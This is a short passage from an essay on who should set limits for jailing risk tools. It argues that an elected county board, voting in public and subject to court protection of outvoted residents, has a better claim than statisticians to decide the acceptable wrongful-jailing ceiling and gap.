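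Participation has limits, though. The agency may choose the members of its advisory committee and then ignore their advice. A majority of residents might also accept a high rate of wrongful jailing because they expect other people to be jailed. Even so, an elected county board has a better claim to decide than statisticians do, as long as courts can still protect residents who are outvoted. Statisticians can calculate the effects of each limit but have no special authority to decide who should bear them. The board should vote in public on the ceiling and the acceptable gap, so that residents who object know whom to hold responsible.
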